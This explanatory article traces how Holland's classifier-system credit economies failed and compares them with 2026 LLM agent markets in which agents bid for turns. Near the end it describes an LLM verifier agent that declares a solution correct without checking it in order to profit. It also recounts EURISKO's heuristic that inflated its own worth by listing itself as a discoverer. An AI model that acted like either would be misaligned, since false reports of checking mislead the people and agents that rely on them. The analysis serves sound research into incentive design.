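# Why Classifier-System Economies Failed, and What That Predicts for LLM Agents That Bid to Act

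## How did a classifier system pay its rules?

A classifier system is a learning program made up of many short if-then rules that compete for the right to act. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, introduced the idea in 1976 and built the first working version with Judith Reitman two years later. From 1980 onward, his design ran as a small economy. Each rule held a stock of credit, spent some of it to act, and earned it back if its action set up something valuable. Prices, rather than a central part of the program, had to determine which rules were good.

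Classifier-system economies disappointed their builders, but in 2026 several research groups revived the same payment scheme for agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. These agents bid for the right to take the next step on a shared task. Whether the old failures recur depends on what caused them, and the causes lie in which rules paid which others, and when.

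A rule in a classifier system is a string of symbols with a number attached. "Bidding", "paying" and "earning" are names for arithmetic on those numbers.

### The credit problem

Suppose a program wins a game of checkers and receives a single reward signal at the end. The last move deserves some of the credit, but an exchange twenty moves earlier may have opened the board and made the win possible, while another early move did nothing. Arthur Samuel ran into this problem with a checkers program in the 1950s. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), Holland restates it for programs made of rules, asking which of the early-acting rules should get credit for "setting the stage" for a later success.

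One method was to keep a log, as the 1978 program CS-1 did. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes how CS-1 recorded, in order, every rule that had supplied an action since the last reward. When the next reward came, the program went back through the record and adjusted each rule's reward prediction, sharply cutting any that had been too high. With this method, CS-1 learned a maze with seven locations and two possible actions, and a system trained on that maze then learned a larger one faster than an untrained system did.

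A log of this kind has to cover everything between one reward and the next. Holland had larger systems in mind, with many rules active at once and long stretches without reward, and he wanted a scheme that would pass credit back to earlier rules without a log.

### Rules, messages and the auction

Each rule has a condition and an action. The condition is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # means "don't care". For example, the condition 1#1 matches the messages 111 and 101. A condition with more # symbols covers more situations, so counting them shows how general the rule is.

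At every time step, the system encodes the state of the environment as a binary string and puts it on a shared message list. It then compares every rule's condition with every message on the list. A rule that matches may post its own message for the next time step, and some messages also trigger an action in the outside world. One rule can set off another by posting a message that satisfies the other's condition, and a series of such links that ends in a reward forms a chain.

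In an ordinary system of this type every matching rule would fire. Holland's bucket brigade (the name comes from the lines of people who pass water hand to hand toward a fire) adds an auction. Matching rules bid, and only the winners post their messages. The bid is

b = c × r × s

where s is the rule's strength, the number that serves as its capital; r is its specificity, a measure of how much of the condition is filled in with 0s and 1s; and c is a constant well below one, for which Holland suggests 1/4 or 1/8. Specificity enters on the broad assumption that a rule which demands more information before it fires is more likely to suit the situation at hand. Holland's text treats r as a count of positions, but Bull gives it as the fraction of the condition that is not #, and the fraction is the safer reading: with a count, and c at 1/8, a rule with ten filled positions would bid more than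 it owned.

In the 1985 description, the highest bidders win. The standard version that Bull describes chooses winners at random, with chances proportional to their bids, so weak and untested rules sometimes win.

Then the money moves. A winner loses its whole bid. The rules whose messages satisfied the winner's condition are its suppliers, and they split the bid equally. One time step later the winner has become a supplier itself, and if its message helps another rule to win, it collects a share of that rule's bid. Payoff, the reward that enters from the environment, goes in equal parts to all the rules active at the moment it arrives. Over one round of buying and selling, then,

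new strength = old strength − own bid + share of the next winners' bids + share of any payoff.

Holland compares each rule to a "middleman" and calls the environment the system's ultimate consumer. A rule survives only if its customers pay it, on average, at least as much as it pays its suppliers. Its customers must also break even, so a rule tends to be profitable only if it belongs to a sequence that leads to payoff.

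Researchers never quite settled which rules should receive the payoff. Bull points out that the 1985 paper shares it among all active rules, whereas Holland's 1986 account gives it only to the rule that produced the system's last output. This choice determines whether a rule can collect the payoff simply by being active at the right moment.

Strength also influenced which rules reproduced. At intervals a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, picked two parent rules, favouring strong ones. It cut both strings at the same point, swapped the tails and made a few random changes. The two offspring replaced weak rules. An error in assigning credit would therefore affect both which rules could act and which new rules entered the population.

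### A chain of three rules

In this example, three rules, A, B and C, always fire in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100, and c × r is 0.1 for all of them, so each bids a tenth of its strength. After C acts, the environment delivers a payoff of 50. No other rules compete, and only C is active when the payoff arrives. A responds to a message from the environment, so A's bid goes to the environment and leaves the economy.

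On the first repetition, A pays 10 and drops to 90. B pays 10 to A, which brings A back to 100. C pays 10 to B, which brings B back to 100. C then receives 50 and finishes at 140, so only C has gained.

On the second repetition C bids a tenth of 140, which is 14. B pays 10 and receives 14, so it ends at 104. A pays 10 and receives 10, so it has still gained nothing.

On the third, B's bid is 10.4. A pays 10, receives 10.4 and shows its first profit, of 0.4.

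| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After repetition 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After repetition 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After repetition 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Equilibrium | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Credit moves back one link per repetition, and the first instalment to reach A is tiny.

The last row shows the rules' strengths once they stop changing. C loses a tenth of its strength each time and gains 50, so it settles at a strength of 500, where its bid is 50. B loses a tenth of its own strength and gains C's bid of 50, so it also settles at 500, and the same reasoning applies to A. At that point, each payoff brings 50 into the economy, A's bid takes 50 out, and each rule passes on exactly what it receives. Every bid equals the value of what the action leads to, which is what one would want from a price.

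C takes 7 repetitions to get halfway from 100 to 500, B takes 17 and A takes 27.

At this equilibrium, a rule's distance from the payoff does not affect its final bid. The first rule in a chain of thirty would eventually bid 50 too, so the arithmetic does not favour a short route over a long one. Stewart Wilson noticed this in 1985 in ANIMAT, a simplified classifier system that steered a simulated animal toward food on a grid. The system found effective paths, but Bull quotes Wilson as saying that it had "nothing which preferentially reinforces the most expeditious classifiers".

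The other is that strength tracks an average. If C's payoff of 50 arrived only half the time, at random, C's strength would hover around 250 and its bid around 25, the same as for a rule that earned a steady 25. A rule that is right in some situations and wrong in others can therefore have the same strength as a reliable but mediocre one. *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (Smith, 2008), an economist's model of the bucket brigade, derives the general result that a traditional rule's steady-state bid equals its expected average return, however widely the returns vary around that average. CS-1 had been stricter, because it penalised predictions that were too high. Bull considers the move from consistent prediction to average profit perhaps the most significant change between the two designs, though only with hindsight.

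### What Holland expected

The 1985 paper contains no experiments. It argues that four consequences follow from the payment rules, and later researchers measured real systems against these arguments.

The first concerns cheating. A rule C might need both a certain state of the environment and a message from another rule before it can fire. A rule that earns C's bid puts the environment in that state and sends the message. A parasitic rule sends only the message, so it could collect C's bid without doing the work. Holland's answer is that the parasite will usually lose strength. It pays its own bid, but the environment is often in the wrong state, so C often fails to fire and the parasite collects nothing. Repeated losses weaken the parasite until it can no longer compete.

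The arithmetic of the three-rule chain supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Suppose C bids 50 and happens to fire after one in five of the parasite's messages. The parasite then receives 10 on average and settles at a strength of about 100, against 500 for an honest supplier. It survives, but the honest supplier easily outbids it, which is enough as long as the honest supplier exists and the two compete for the same slot. Holland mentions, but leaves out of his illustration, a "more interesting case" in which the honest rule and the parasite are active at the same moment. This case is harder because C's bid would then be split equally between them.

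The second prediction is that default hierarchies would emerge on their own. A default hierarchy is a general rule that covers most cases, together with more specific rules that override it where it errs. Suppose the rule 1## gives the right response to the messages 100, 101 and 110 and the wrong one to 111. It still earns enough to survive. The genetic algorithm, which readily produces refinements of strong rules, eventually produces the rule 111 with the correct response. This exception specifies all three positions where the default specifies one, so at equal strength it bids three times as much and usually wins. Only winning rules pay, so the exception saves the default from paying a bid it would not have recovered. The two rules therefore help each other survive, and together they replace four fully specified ones. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and Holland expected the process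 to keep adding finer layers. The argument depends on the exception and the default having equal strength.

Third, Holland concedes that a local scheme looks slow on long chains, since credit needs on the order of n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the payoff. He proposes a "bridging" rule that stays active through a whole episode. His example is a plan for going home. The details change daily with the errands and where the car is parked, but one general rule, "going home", stays active from the first step until arrival. Because it is active at the end, it receives a share of the payoff. The rule that started the plan also sent the message that activated "going home". That makes the starting rule one of its suppliers, so it receives a larger payment the next time the plan runs. In a chain of twenty rules, the first would profit on the second repetition instead of the twentieth.

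This works only under the 1985 version of the contract. The "going home" rule gets its share because it is active when the reward arrives. If the environment paid only the rule behind the final output, as in the 1986 account, the bridge would have no payoff to pass back. The 1985 version is also in some tension with the first prediction, since a parasite could collect the reward the same way a useful bridge does, by being active at the right time.

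The last of the four predictions is that the scheme needs no complicated "bookkeeping" and no memory over long sequences. This follows from the construction, because each payment involves only the rules active now and those active one step earlier, so the system can discard everything before that. This is the design's most attractive property. The other three predictions amount to a claim that purely local payments are still enough to deprive freeloading rules of income, separate general rules from their exceptions, and reach the rules that start a long plan.

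### The verdict of 1989

In 1989 Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg published a critical review of the first decade of classifier systems. Both had worked in the field. Wilson had built ANIMAT, and Holland had cited Goldberg's 1983 dissertation, on operating gas pipelines, as a concrete example of a default hierarchy forming.

Later accounts that cite the review agree on the overall picture. Bull writes that Holland's full system was rather complex, and that people who worked with it had difficulty obtaining the behaviour Holland had envisaged, despite numerous modifications. Smith finds "severe weaknesses" in the ability of classifier systems to develop and support groups of rules that solve problems together. The two worst cases are default hierarchies and long chains, both of which Holland had expected the bidding to produce.

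On this account, the trouble was cooperation between rules. Classifier systems did learn. CS-1 solved its mazes, ANIMAT found its food, and in 1987 Wilson's BOOLE learned to compute logical functions of six and eleven input bits. But BOOLE was a version for tasks with an immediate reward, and therefore no chains of rules. An economy is of little use in such tasks because no rule depends on another to create the conditions for it to act.

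According to Smith, the repairs also came slowly because classifier systems lacked a well-defined mathematical description. Researchers tested and published many modifications without a firm understanding of what they were modifying. Bull writes that interest in the field waned. It recovered only after 1995, when Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that bred rules for the accuracy of their predictions rather than the credit they had accumulated.

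## How do LLM agents bid for the right to act?

Most teams of LLM agents work under an orchestrator, a central model or program that splits up the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 papers and systems relevant to training such teams, and classifies 18 as centralized, 13 as hierarchical and only 4 as swarms.

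An agent market has no orchestrator. The agents bid for the action right, which is permission to take the next step on the task, and the highest bidder gets it. Three designs of this kind appeared in 2026. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a fixed bid and relied on bankruptcy to remove bad agents. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, trained small networks to bid. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had the language models write their own bids and then trained the models. In all three, the agent that acts pays the agent that acted just before it, as in the bucket brigade.

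### A proof for selfish bidders

Holland argued that local payments would steer a whole system toward good decisions, but he did not prove it. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) knew of no proof for any of the schemes descended from his. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, they gave one for a modified auction.

Chang and colleagues study a Markov decision process, a task in which each action moves the world from one state to another and may bring a reward, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy picks an action for every state, and the optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run. Chang and colleagues assign each possible action to a separate agent. The agents bid for the current state, the winner performs its action, and the agents then bid for the new state.

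Suppose every agent bids its Q-value, the reinforcement learning term for the total reward the group can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act from then on. Then the highest bidder is always the agent that should act, and the auctions together produce the optimal policy. The remaining problem is getting selfish agents to bid their Q-values.

For a single sale, a second-price auction is enough to make bidding one's true value the best strategy, whatever the others do. The highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. Suppose acting is worth 8 to an agent and its best rival bids 6. Any bid above 6 wins at a price of 6, so bidding 6.5 instead of 8 saves nothing, and it would lose the sale if the rival bid 7. Bidding 10 instead of 8 changes the result only if the rival bids between 8 and 10, and then the agent pays more than acting is worth to it.

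In a sequence of sales, though, the value of acting now depends on what the next buyer will offer. Chang and colleagues define the winner's profit at each step as

profit = reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step)

where γ is a discount on later income. Because each agent's income now depends on other agents' bids, honesty is no longer best against every possible behaviour. It is still a Nash equilibrium: as long as all the others bid truthfully, no agent gains by doing otherwise.

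Under this formula, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so a sale can create money. An agent with no close rival could bid 1,000 and pay 6, while its predecessor received 1,000. Earlier agents would then compete fiercely to reach a state worth far less than that. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and they address it by putting at least two copies of every agent into the auction. Copies have the same valuation, so the top two bids are equal and the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives.

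The paper's main theorem shows that in this society of clones, it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid its true long-run value. Each winner then pays a price equal to its own bid, so the payments at equilibrium are the same as under Holland's rules. The second-price rule changes the agents' incentives before they reach that equilibrium.

Learning agents may never reach a good equilibrium even when one exists, and there can be bad equilibria too. Suppose two agents without clones value the right to act at 1 and 2. If the agent with the lower valuation bids 100 and the other bids 0, neither has a reason to change its bid. The lower-valuation agent wins and pays nothing, and the other could win only by paying 100. Clones make this outcome somewhat harder to sustain, because every agent then faces a rival with the same valuation.

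Chang and colleagues tested the idea with small neural networks, not language models, as bidders. One test was a corridor of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end and a limit of 20 steps. Societies without clones failed to find the best policy under any of three payment rules. With clones, the best results came from a rule that passes the second-highest bid to the seller, so that no money enters from outside. The subsidised rule produced bubbles even with clones, and the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. Competition between clones was only approximately perfect, even in this small environment, because the networks drew their bids at random from a learned distribution and two copies of an agent rarely bid the same amount.

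### Where the bid comes from

In Economy of Minds, an agent consists of a wake-up prompt, an action prompt, a bid and a stock of wealth. All agents run on the same LLM, whose weights never change. At each step, the program shows the LLM the current state of the task and each agent's wake-up prompt, and the LLM answers whether that agent should be eligible. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins. It pays its whole bid to the previous winner (or to the house, if it is the first to act), and its action prompt produces the next move. The reward for the outcome goes to the agent that acted last.

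The program sets an agent's bid once, when the agent first becomes eligible to act, and never changes it. The bid is slightly above the highest competing one, which guarantees the agent at least one turn. If the incumbents bid 3 and 5, for example, a newcomer might bid 5.1. If the next agent then pays the newcomer 6, the newcomer gains 0.9 each time it acts. If the next agent pays only 4, the newcomer loses 1.1 each time, until its wealth runs out.

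Each agent's bid is fixed, but bids rise across the population because profitable agents are copied and each copy bids slightly more. Bids stop rising when a further increase would lose money. Qi and colleagues prove that in a recurring situation, the highest surviving bid ends up within one increment of the true value. The proof assumes that payoffs stay stable and that good new agents keep arriving. Qi and colleagues also tried bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's scheme, and bids written by the LLM, but kept fixed bids because those worked best.

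Every agent pays rent at intervals, so idle agents gradually lose wealth, and the program deletes any agent that runs out. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the program removes it, restores the other agents' wealth to what it was before the task, and reruns the task, up to a set number of tries. An LLM writes the replacements, some as small variations on the richest agent ("exploitation") and others as corrected versions of failed agents ("exploration"). After training, Qi and colleagues freeze the population and switch off all payments, so during testing the auction only decides who acts. Constantine, Pan and Ganesh's *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* describes similar preliminary experiments in which communities of theorem-proving agents evolve according to their profits and losses.

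Gemp and colleagues worried instead about why anyone would enter an agent in such a market. An agent bidding against its own clone pays exactly what the action right is worth to it and makes no profit, so no owner of a profitable agent would volunteer to copy it. They therefore populate their market with similar agents that differ in running costs, prompts or access to data. The best of them can bid less than its own valuation, which economists call bid shading, and still win.

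Without clones, the second-price rule needs a subsidy to cover the gap between the top two bids. Passing on only the second-highest bid avoids the subsidy but can leave the early agents in a chain with too little income to cover their costs. Gemp and colleagues settled on Holland's rule, the first-price auction, in which the winner pays what it bid. Even this rule fails when a state has only one possible buyer. They cite *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) for the finding that such markets achieve high total welfare when competition is strong enough, even though agents shade their bids.

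In this design the LLMs again stay frozen, and each agent has a small separate network that learns to bid. The network estimates what the next winner will pay for the agent's output, minus the cost of running the model, and chooses what fraction of that value to offer. In mirror descent, the version that worked best on the research and question-answering tasks, the fraction falls after every win and rises after every loss. For example, an agent that values a state at 10 cents and offers 70% bids 7 cents. With a step size of 0.1, a win moves its target to about 63% and a loss moves it to about 77%, so its bids stay near the lowest bid that would win.

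One might expect an LLM simply to name its price. *MarketBench* (2026) points out that market mechanisms work only when agents can price their own costs and constraints accurately, and Gemp and colleagues cite it in describing off-the-shelf models as badly calibrated judges of their own success and token costs. (Tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge for LLM use.)

In Gemp and colleagues' language tasks, the agents set the prices, but a central component still does much of the routing before they bid. This component is an additional LLM, the assessor, which reads the work so far. In two of the three tasks, it rates every agent from 0 to 10 for usefulness at the next step. The bidding networks receive almost nothing except these scores, so they learn roughly how much a score of 8 is worth. For one task, Gemp and colleagues even wrote the order of work into the assessor's instructions: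 the agent that composes the final answer must score 0 or 1 while facts are still missing.

Xu and colleagues train the language models themselves. Each of their three agents has its own weights and role. In the Minecraft version, a Logger, a Miner and a Smith share control of one character who needs an iron pickaxe. Each may issue only instructions that begin with certain verbs. Before every turn, each model reads the inventory and recent history, writes a sentence of reasoning, and bids 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. If all three bid zero, nobody acts.

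The bid is a share of future income instead of a sum of money. If turn t brings an immediate reward r(t) and its winner bid b(t), the value accumulated at that turn is

v(t) = r(t) + b(t+1) × v(t+1)

and the agent that acted keeps (1 − b(t)) × v(t) as its credit. Suppose three turns have winning bids of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a reward of 10 arrives at the end. The last agent keeps 2 and passes back 8. The middle one keeps 3.2 of that 8 and passes back 4.8. The first keeps 2.88, and the remaining 1.92 disappears because there is nobody before it to pay.

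These credits never accumulate as wealth. They only determine how strongly training reinforces each agent's actions, so no agent can go bankrupt, and one that has earned nothing can still bid 0.8. The training program uses a separate signal to adjust the bids. It returns to a turn in which at least two agents made a nonzero bid, redraws the winner's bid until it falls below the runner-up's, and plays out the rest of the episode again with the runner-up acting on that turn. It then trains the original winner toward whichever of its two bids led to more total reward. Because that total is the whole team's reward, agents never learn to bid for their own profit, and the system is less like a market than its terms suggest.

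### Procurement runs the other way

In a procurement auction, a buyer announces a job and sellers compete to offer the best terms. *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu et al., 2026) organises LLM agents this way, and contractors auction parts of their jobs to subcontractors. As Gemp and colleagues describe it, one central model estimates what the work is worth, and the participants estimate only their own costs. Payment follows the tree of contracts, whereas in a sequential auction it goes back along the chain of agents that have already acted.

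*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) uses a procurement auction to choose a model. Each seller reports a surplus, which is the value it expects to deliver minus its cost. The winner's profit is its true surplus minus the runner-up's score, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the 8-against-6 example. This proof doesn't need clones because nobody resells anything.

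### Results against a single agent

Qi and colleagues trained Economy of Minds on 100 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, easiest first. They started with planner, executor and verifier agents and capped their replies at 64 to 256 tokens, too few for any one agent to solve a whole problem. With Llama-3.1-8B as the shared model, the untrained population scored 15.9% on the test problems and the best trained run scored 57.0%. The officially reported score for the same model working alone without the cap is 51.9%.

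However, the mean across runs was 43.9%, so a typical trained population did worse than the single agent. The claim to have beaten the single agent is based on the best run. The mean is still a large improvement on 15.9%, given that each agent could write only a few lines.

Each agent could use one of four tools to answer financial research questions. After 30 training questions, the population averaged 52.5% on a 20-question test, against 45.0% for a single agent with all four tools. That is a difference of one and a half questions. The economy did better on a problem of routing data cheaply between cloud regions. Its average cost over three attempts was 673, against 930 for OpenEvolve, a single-agent evolutionary coding system that ran for ten times as many rounds.

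Gemp and colleagues built their News Market from 1,000 invented corporate scandals, which no model could have memorised. Each scandal has four documents, one for each of four publishers, and answering a question about it means following a trail from one publisher to the next. Two agents per publisher compete, one with narrow search queries and one with broad ones, and a sales agent writes the answer. They compare this market with single agents that alternate between reasoning and searching.

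| | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market of agents, same small model | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Single agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

The market performs nearly as well as the larger model at about a tenth of the price. The assessor accounts for nearly half of the market's cost. The single agents worked from instructions alone, while the market was measured over the last 100 episodes of a training run, so some of the gain may come from practice on the task.

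The market's advantage disappeared on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. It scored 85.0% against 84.8% for the single small-model agent, and cost about eight times as much with the assessor included. The market had a larger advantage on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. In that setup, a submitter agent bids against agents that bid to check or revise the current solution, and the work ends when the submitter wins. The market scored 74.8% with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem, compared with 71.8% for always revising twice and 72.6% for a prompted orchestrator that decided when to revise.

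Xu and colleagues compared their three trained agents with one model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave both the same training compute and tested them on worlds, routes and questions held out from training.

| Held-out test | Single model | Three bidding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, 32 worlds (mean reward, maximum 140) | 20.3 ± 4.1 | 41.5 ± 5.9 |
| Robot navigation, 88 routes (mean reward) | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 1.23 ± 0.18 |
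| Research questions, 50 (accuracy) | 9.0 ± 2.1% | 21.0 ± 4.1% |

A market beats a single agent most clearly in these results, where all three scores are at least double the baseline. The scores are still low, and the comparison is not quite equal because the swarm has three sets of weights and the baseline has one.

### How much of this does the auction explain?

A population of agents can improve for reasons that have little to do with bidding. Qi and colleagues checked for this by removing parts of Economy of Minds and testing the system on the finance questions.

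| Version | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without exploitation (variations on rich agents) | 33.5% |
| Without exploration (corrected versions of failed agents) | 26.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, less than one test question is worth, while removing exploration halved the score. This suggests that most of the improvement came from an LLM rewriting prompts after failures, using bankruptcy to identify which prompts needed rewriting.

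Bidding mattered more in the other two systems. When Gemp and colleagues replaced mirror descent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, success in the News Market fell from 73.4% to 40.0%, below that of the single small-model agent. The agents and the auction rule stayed the same, so the higher success rate depended on good bids. It is harder to tell whether the bids added anything to the assessor's advice, because the News Market comparison has no version in which the agent with the highest score acts without bidding.

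The Minecraft experiments come closest to isolating the auction's effect. Xu and colleagues trained the same three specialists to take turns in a fixed rotation, and their reward stayed at about 15, below that of the single model, so the extra weights do not explain the auction's gain. When the auction chose who acted but random numbers replaced the bids in the credit formula, reward reached about 31. When the real bids were used both to choose who acted and to divide the credit, it reached about 42. Choosing who acts seems to account for more of the gain than dividing the credit does.

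After reinforcement learning, the agents also divided the turns more sensibly. The Logger's share of turns late in an episode, when the character should mostly have been underground, fell from about 80% to about 45%, while the Miner's rose from about 10% to about 40%.

### What changed from Holland's rules

| | Who may bid | Who sets the bid | Who receives payment | What learns | What removes an agent |
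|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier system | Rules whose conditions match a message | A formula: constant × specificity × strength | The rules that supplied the matching messages | Strengths; the genetic algorithm breeds new rules | Replacement by offspring when weak |
| Clone society | All agents | A trained neural network | The previous winner | The bidding networks | Nothing |
| Economy of Minds | Agents whose wake-up prompt gets a yes | The entry rule, once | The previous winner | The population, through rewritten prompts | Bankruptcy, hastened by rent |
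| Sequential auctions | Agents eligible for the current state | A small trained network | The previous winner | Valuations and shading | Failure to cover its costs |
| Market-based post-training | All three agents | The LLM itself, in text | The previous winner, as training credit | The LLM's actions and bids | Nothing |

Holland let many rules act at once, and each paid the rules that had triggered it. In the new systems, one agent wins each step and pays the agent that acted just before it. This is simpler because no bid has to be split, but it loses information about which earlier work the winner used. An LLM agent pays its predecessor even if it ignored everything the predecessor wrote and relied on work from five steps earlier.

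Text replaces the strings of 0, 1 and #. A wake-up prompt can express a condition such as "some part of the plan is unfinished", which no short pattern of bits could capture. It also has no # symbols to count, and none of the new bidding rules includes Holland's bonus for specificity. The way new agents are created has changed even more. The genetic algorithm recombined rules blindly, whereas in Economy of Minds an LLM reads an agent's prompt and revises it. In one run on scientific problems, descendants of a single executor agent were responsible for nine of the eleven successful episodes. The executor's prompt began as four general instructions about careful algebra and grew over five generations into eight checks, including one that compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

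Bids also no longer depend on wealth. In classifier systems, credit moved back along the chain of A, B and C because each rule's bid grew with its strength. Bids in Economy of Minds are fixed, so an early agent's income rises only when a higher-bidding newcomer takes over the next step. Bids that a network learns or an LLM writes can vary with the situation. The same Miner can bid 0.8 when the character is beside exposed iron ore with a stone pickaxe, and nothing when the character has no tools.

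## Why did parasitic rules survive?

Holland expected parasitic rules to go broke. If a parasite sends the message rule C needs without preparing the environment, C often cannot fire. The parasite pays its bid every time but receives nothing from C when C doesn't fire.

This works as long as no other rule does the parasite's job. If an honest supplier is active at the same time, C fires and pays both. Holland set this case aside, but his systems ran many rules at once, so it is unlikely to have been rare.

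### Two suppliers, one bid

Suppose C bids 50, and an honest supplier and a parasite are always active together. C fires every time, and each receives half its bid, or 25. A rule's strength stops changing when its bid equals its average income. If both rules bid a tenth of their strength, as in the three-rule chain, both settle at 250, whereas the honest supplier would have settled at 500 without the parasite. No number in the system now shows which of the two rules does the work.

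The parasite can end up stronger than the honest supplier. A rule bids c × r × s, where c is a constant, r is the rule's specificity and s is its strength. Its strength settles at its average income divided by c × r, so of two rules with the same income, the less specific one ends up stronger. If the parasite's condition is half as specific as the honest supplier's and both rules fire on the same occasions, the parasite settles at 500 and the honest supplier at 250. The genetic algorithm is more likely to choose strong rules as parents, so it would breed from the parasite more often.

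The earlier rules that set up the honest supplier also lose half their earnings from it, because it now bids 25 instead of 50. With four parasites, it would bid only 10.

### The payoff as a commons

The same problem arises on a larger scale when the payoff arrives. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame unclear ownership, a diagnosis they credit to Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. Many rules are active at once in a classifier system, so none clearly owns the reward, and they usually share it. Any rule can then profit by being active at the right time, even if its action makes the system perform worse. Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons, after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains from adding an animal while all bear the damage.

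Suppose four rules are active when a payoff of 100 arrives, so each receives 25. If a fifth rule joins them and its interference cuts the payoff to 80, each of the five receives 16. The newcomer bid 5 to act, so it gains 11 while the system loses 20. The original four lose 9 each, or 36 in total, of which 16 goes to the newcomer and 20 is the drop in the payoff.

Further rules can also profit by joining. If each bids 5 and reduces the payoff by another 20, a sixth rule receives 10 and a seventh about 5.70, but an eighth would receive 2.50 and lose money. Entry therefore stops at seven rules, when the payoff has fallen from 100 to 40. A single newcomer can also do serious harm and still profit. At a bid of 5, the fifth rule would make money as long as the payoff stayed above 25.

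This problem does not correct itself over time. The newcomer's profits raise its strength, and therefore its bid, until it bids 16 and breaks even. The four useful rules lose strength until they also bid 16. If all five rules have equally specific conditions, the harmful rule ends up with the same strength as the useful ones.

Holland's 1986 version paid only the rule behind the system's last output. That would eliminate this commons but not the smaller one, because suppliers would still split every bid.

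The evidence that parasites held back classifier systems is indirect, because it comes from the behavior of whole systems rather than from counts of parasitic rules. Baum and Durdanovic point to the failure of classifier systems to build useful chains. They also cite control runs in which their own economy learned to exploit every way of creating money that they had left open.

The best-known individual parasite arose in Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a different kind of program from the early 1980s. EURISKO invented its own heuristics (rules of thumb for finding new ideas) and gave each one a number for its worth. In his 1983 account, Lenat described a heuristic whose worth rose almost to the top of the scale. It looked for valuable new discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. To prevent this, Lenat put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it.

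Baum and Durdanovic group EURISKO with classifier systems as programs that don't enforce property rights, but the two failed in different ways. The fifth rule in the example gets paid for being present, while EURISKO's heuristic got credit because it could write to the record that determined how much it received.

### Buying a turn and doing nothing with it

The agent markets of 2026 sell each turn to a single agent, so agents no longer share a payment, and a free rider can no longer get paid just for being present. It has to buy the turn first, but it could then sell the work unchanged to the next bidder.

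A free rider should not profit if the same rivals return with the same bids, because it had to outbid everyone it can now sell to. The exact outcome depends on the payment rule. Gemp and colleagues compared three rules, and the table applies each to an idle agent that bids 8 against rivals bidding 6 and 5. In the middle column, the idle agent sells the turn to the rival bidding 6. In the last column, it bids 8 again and buys the turn from itself.

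| Payment rule | Sells to a rival | Wins again |
|---|---|---|
| First price | Pays 8, receives 6: loses 2 | Pays itself 8: no change |
| Second price, subsidised | Pays 6, receives 6: no change | Pays 6, receives 8: gains 2 |
| Second price, no subsidy | Pays 6, receives 5: loses 1 | Pays itself 6: no change |

Running costs reduce every figure in the table. Under the first-price rule, the agent can reduce its loss by bidding barely more than 6, but it cannot make a profit. An idle agent can profit only under the subsidised rule, and only if it may win repeatedly, because the platform contributes the difference between the top two bids each time the agent buys from itself. Gemp and colleagues rejected this rule because the subsidies have no upper limit. The profit it can give an idle agent may be another reason to reject it.

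In Chang and colleagues' society of clones, the top two bids are equal, so the winner can't profit from a gap between them. Discounting also means that an agent loses money by doing nothing. If a state is worth 8 and income one step later counts for 95% as much, an agent that buys the state for 8 and resells it unchanged gets back the equivalent of 7.60.

Economy of Minds uses the first-price rule with fixed bids. An idle agent that outbids its best rival by 0.1 loses 0.1 each time it resells, and it also pays rent, so it slowly goes bankrupt.

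That calculation assumes that the next auction stays the same, which is often false with LLM agents. In Economy of Minds, the text one agent writes can change which agents are eligible to bid next. Suppose a verifier bids 5 and, without checking the solution, writes that it is correct. The solution hasn't changed, but an answering agent with a bid of 8 becomes eligible because a check seems to have taken place. The verifier profits by 3. If the solution is wrong, the answering agent bears the loss, and because its bid is fixed, it cannot offer less for work that nobody checked. The price of an empty check falls only after the agents that overpay for it have gone bankrupt.

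Qi and colleagues' proof that malicious agents eventually go bankrupt does not cover this verifier, because they define a malicious agent as one whose bid exceeds its expected income in every recurring situation where it can act. The verifier's income exceeds its bid, so it counts as a success in the economy, which may copy it.

Idle turns can be hard to spot in the records of Cloudcast, the task of routing data between cloud regions. Near the end of an episode, only finalizers, the agents that submit the program, may bid. In one episode, finalizers took the last six turns. They can also recheck a program before submitting it, so the extra turns may have been useful, but the payments would have been the same if they were not.

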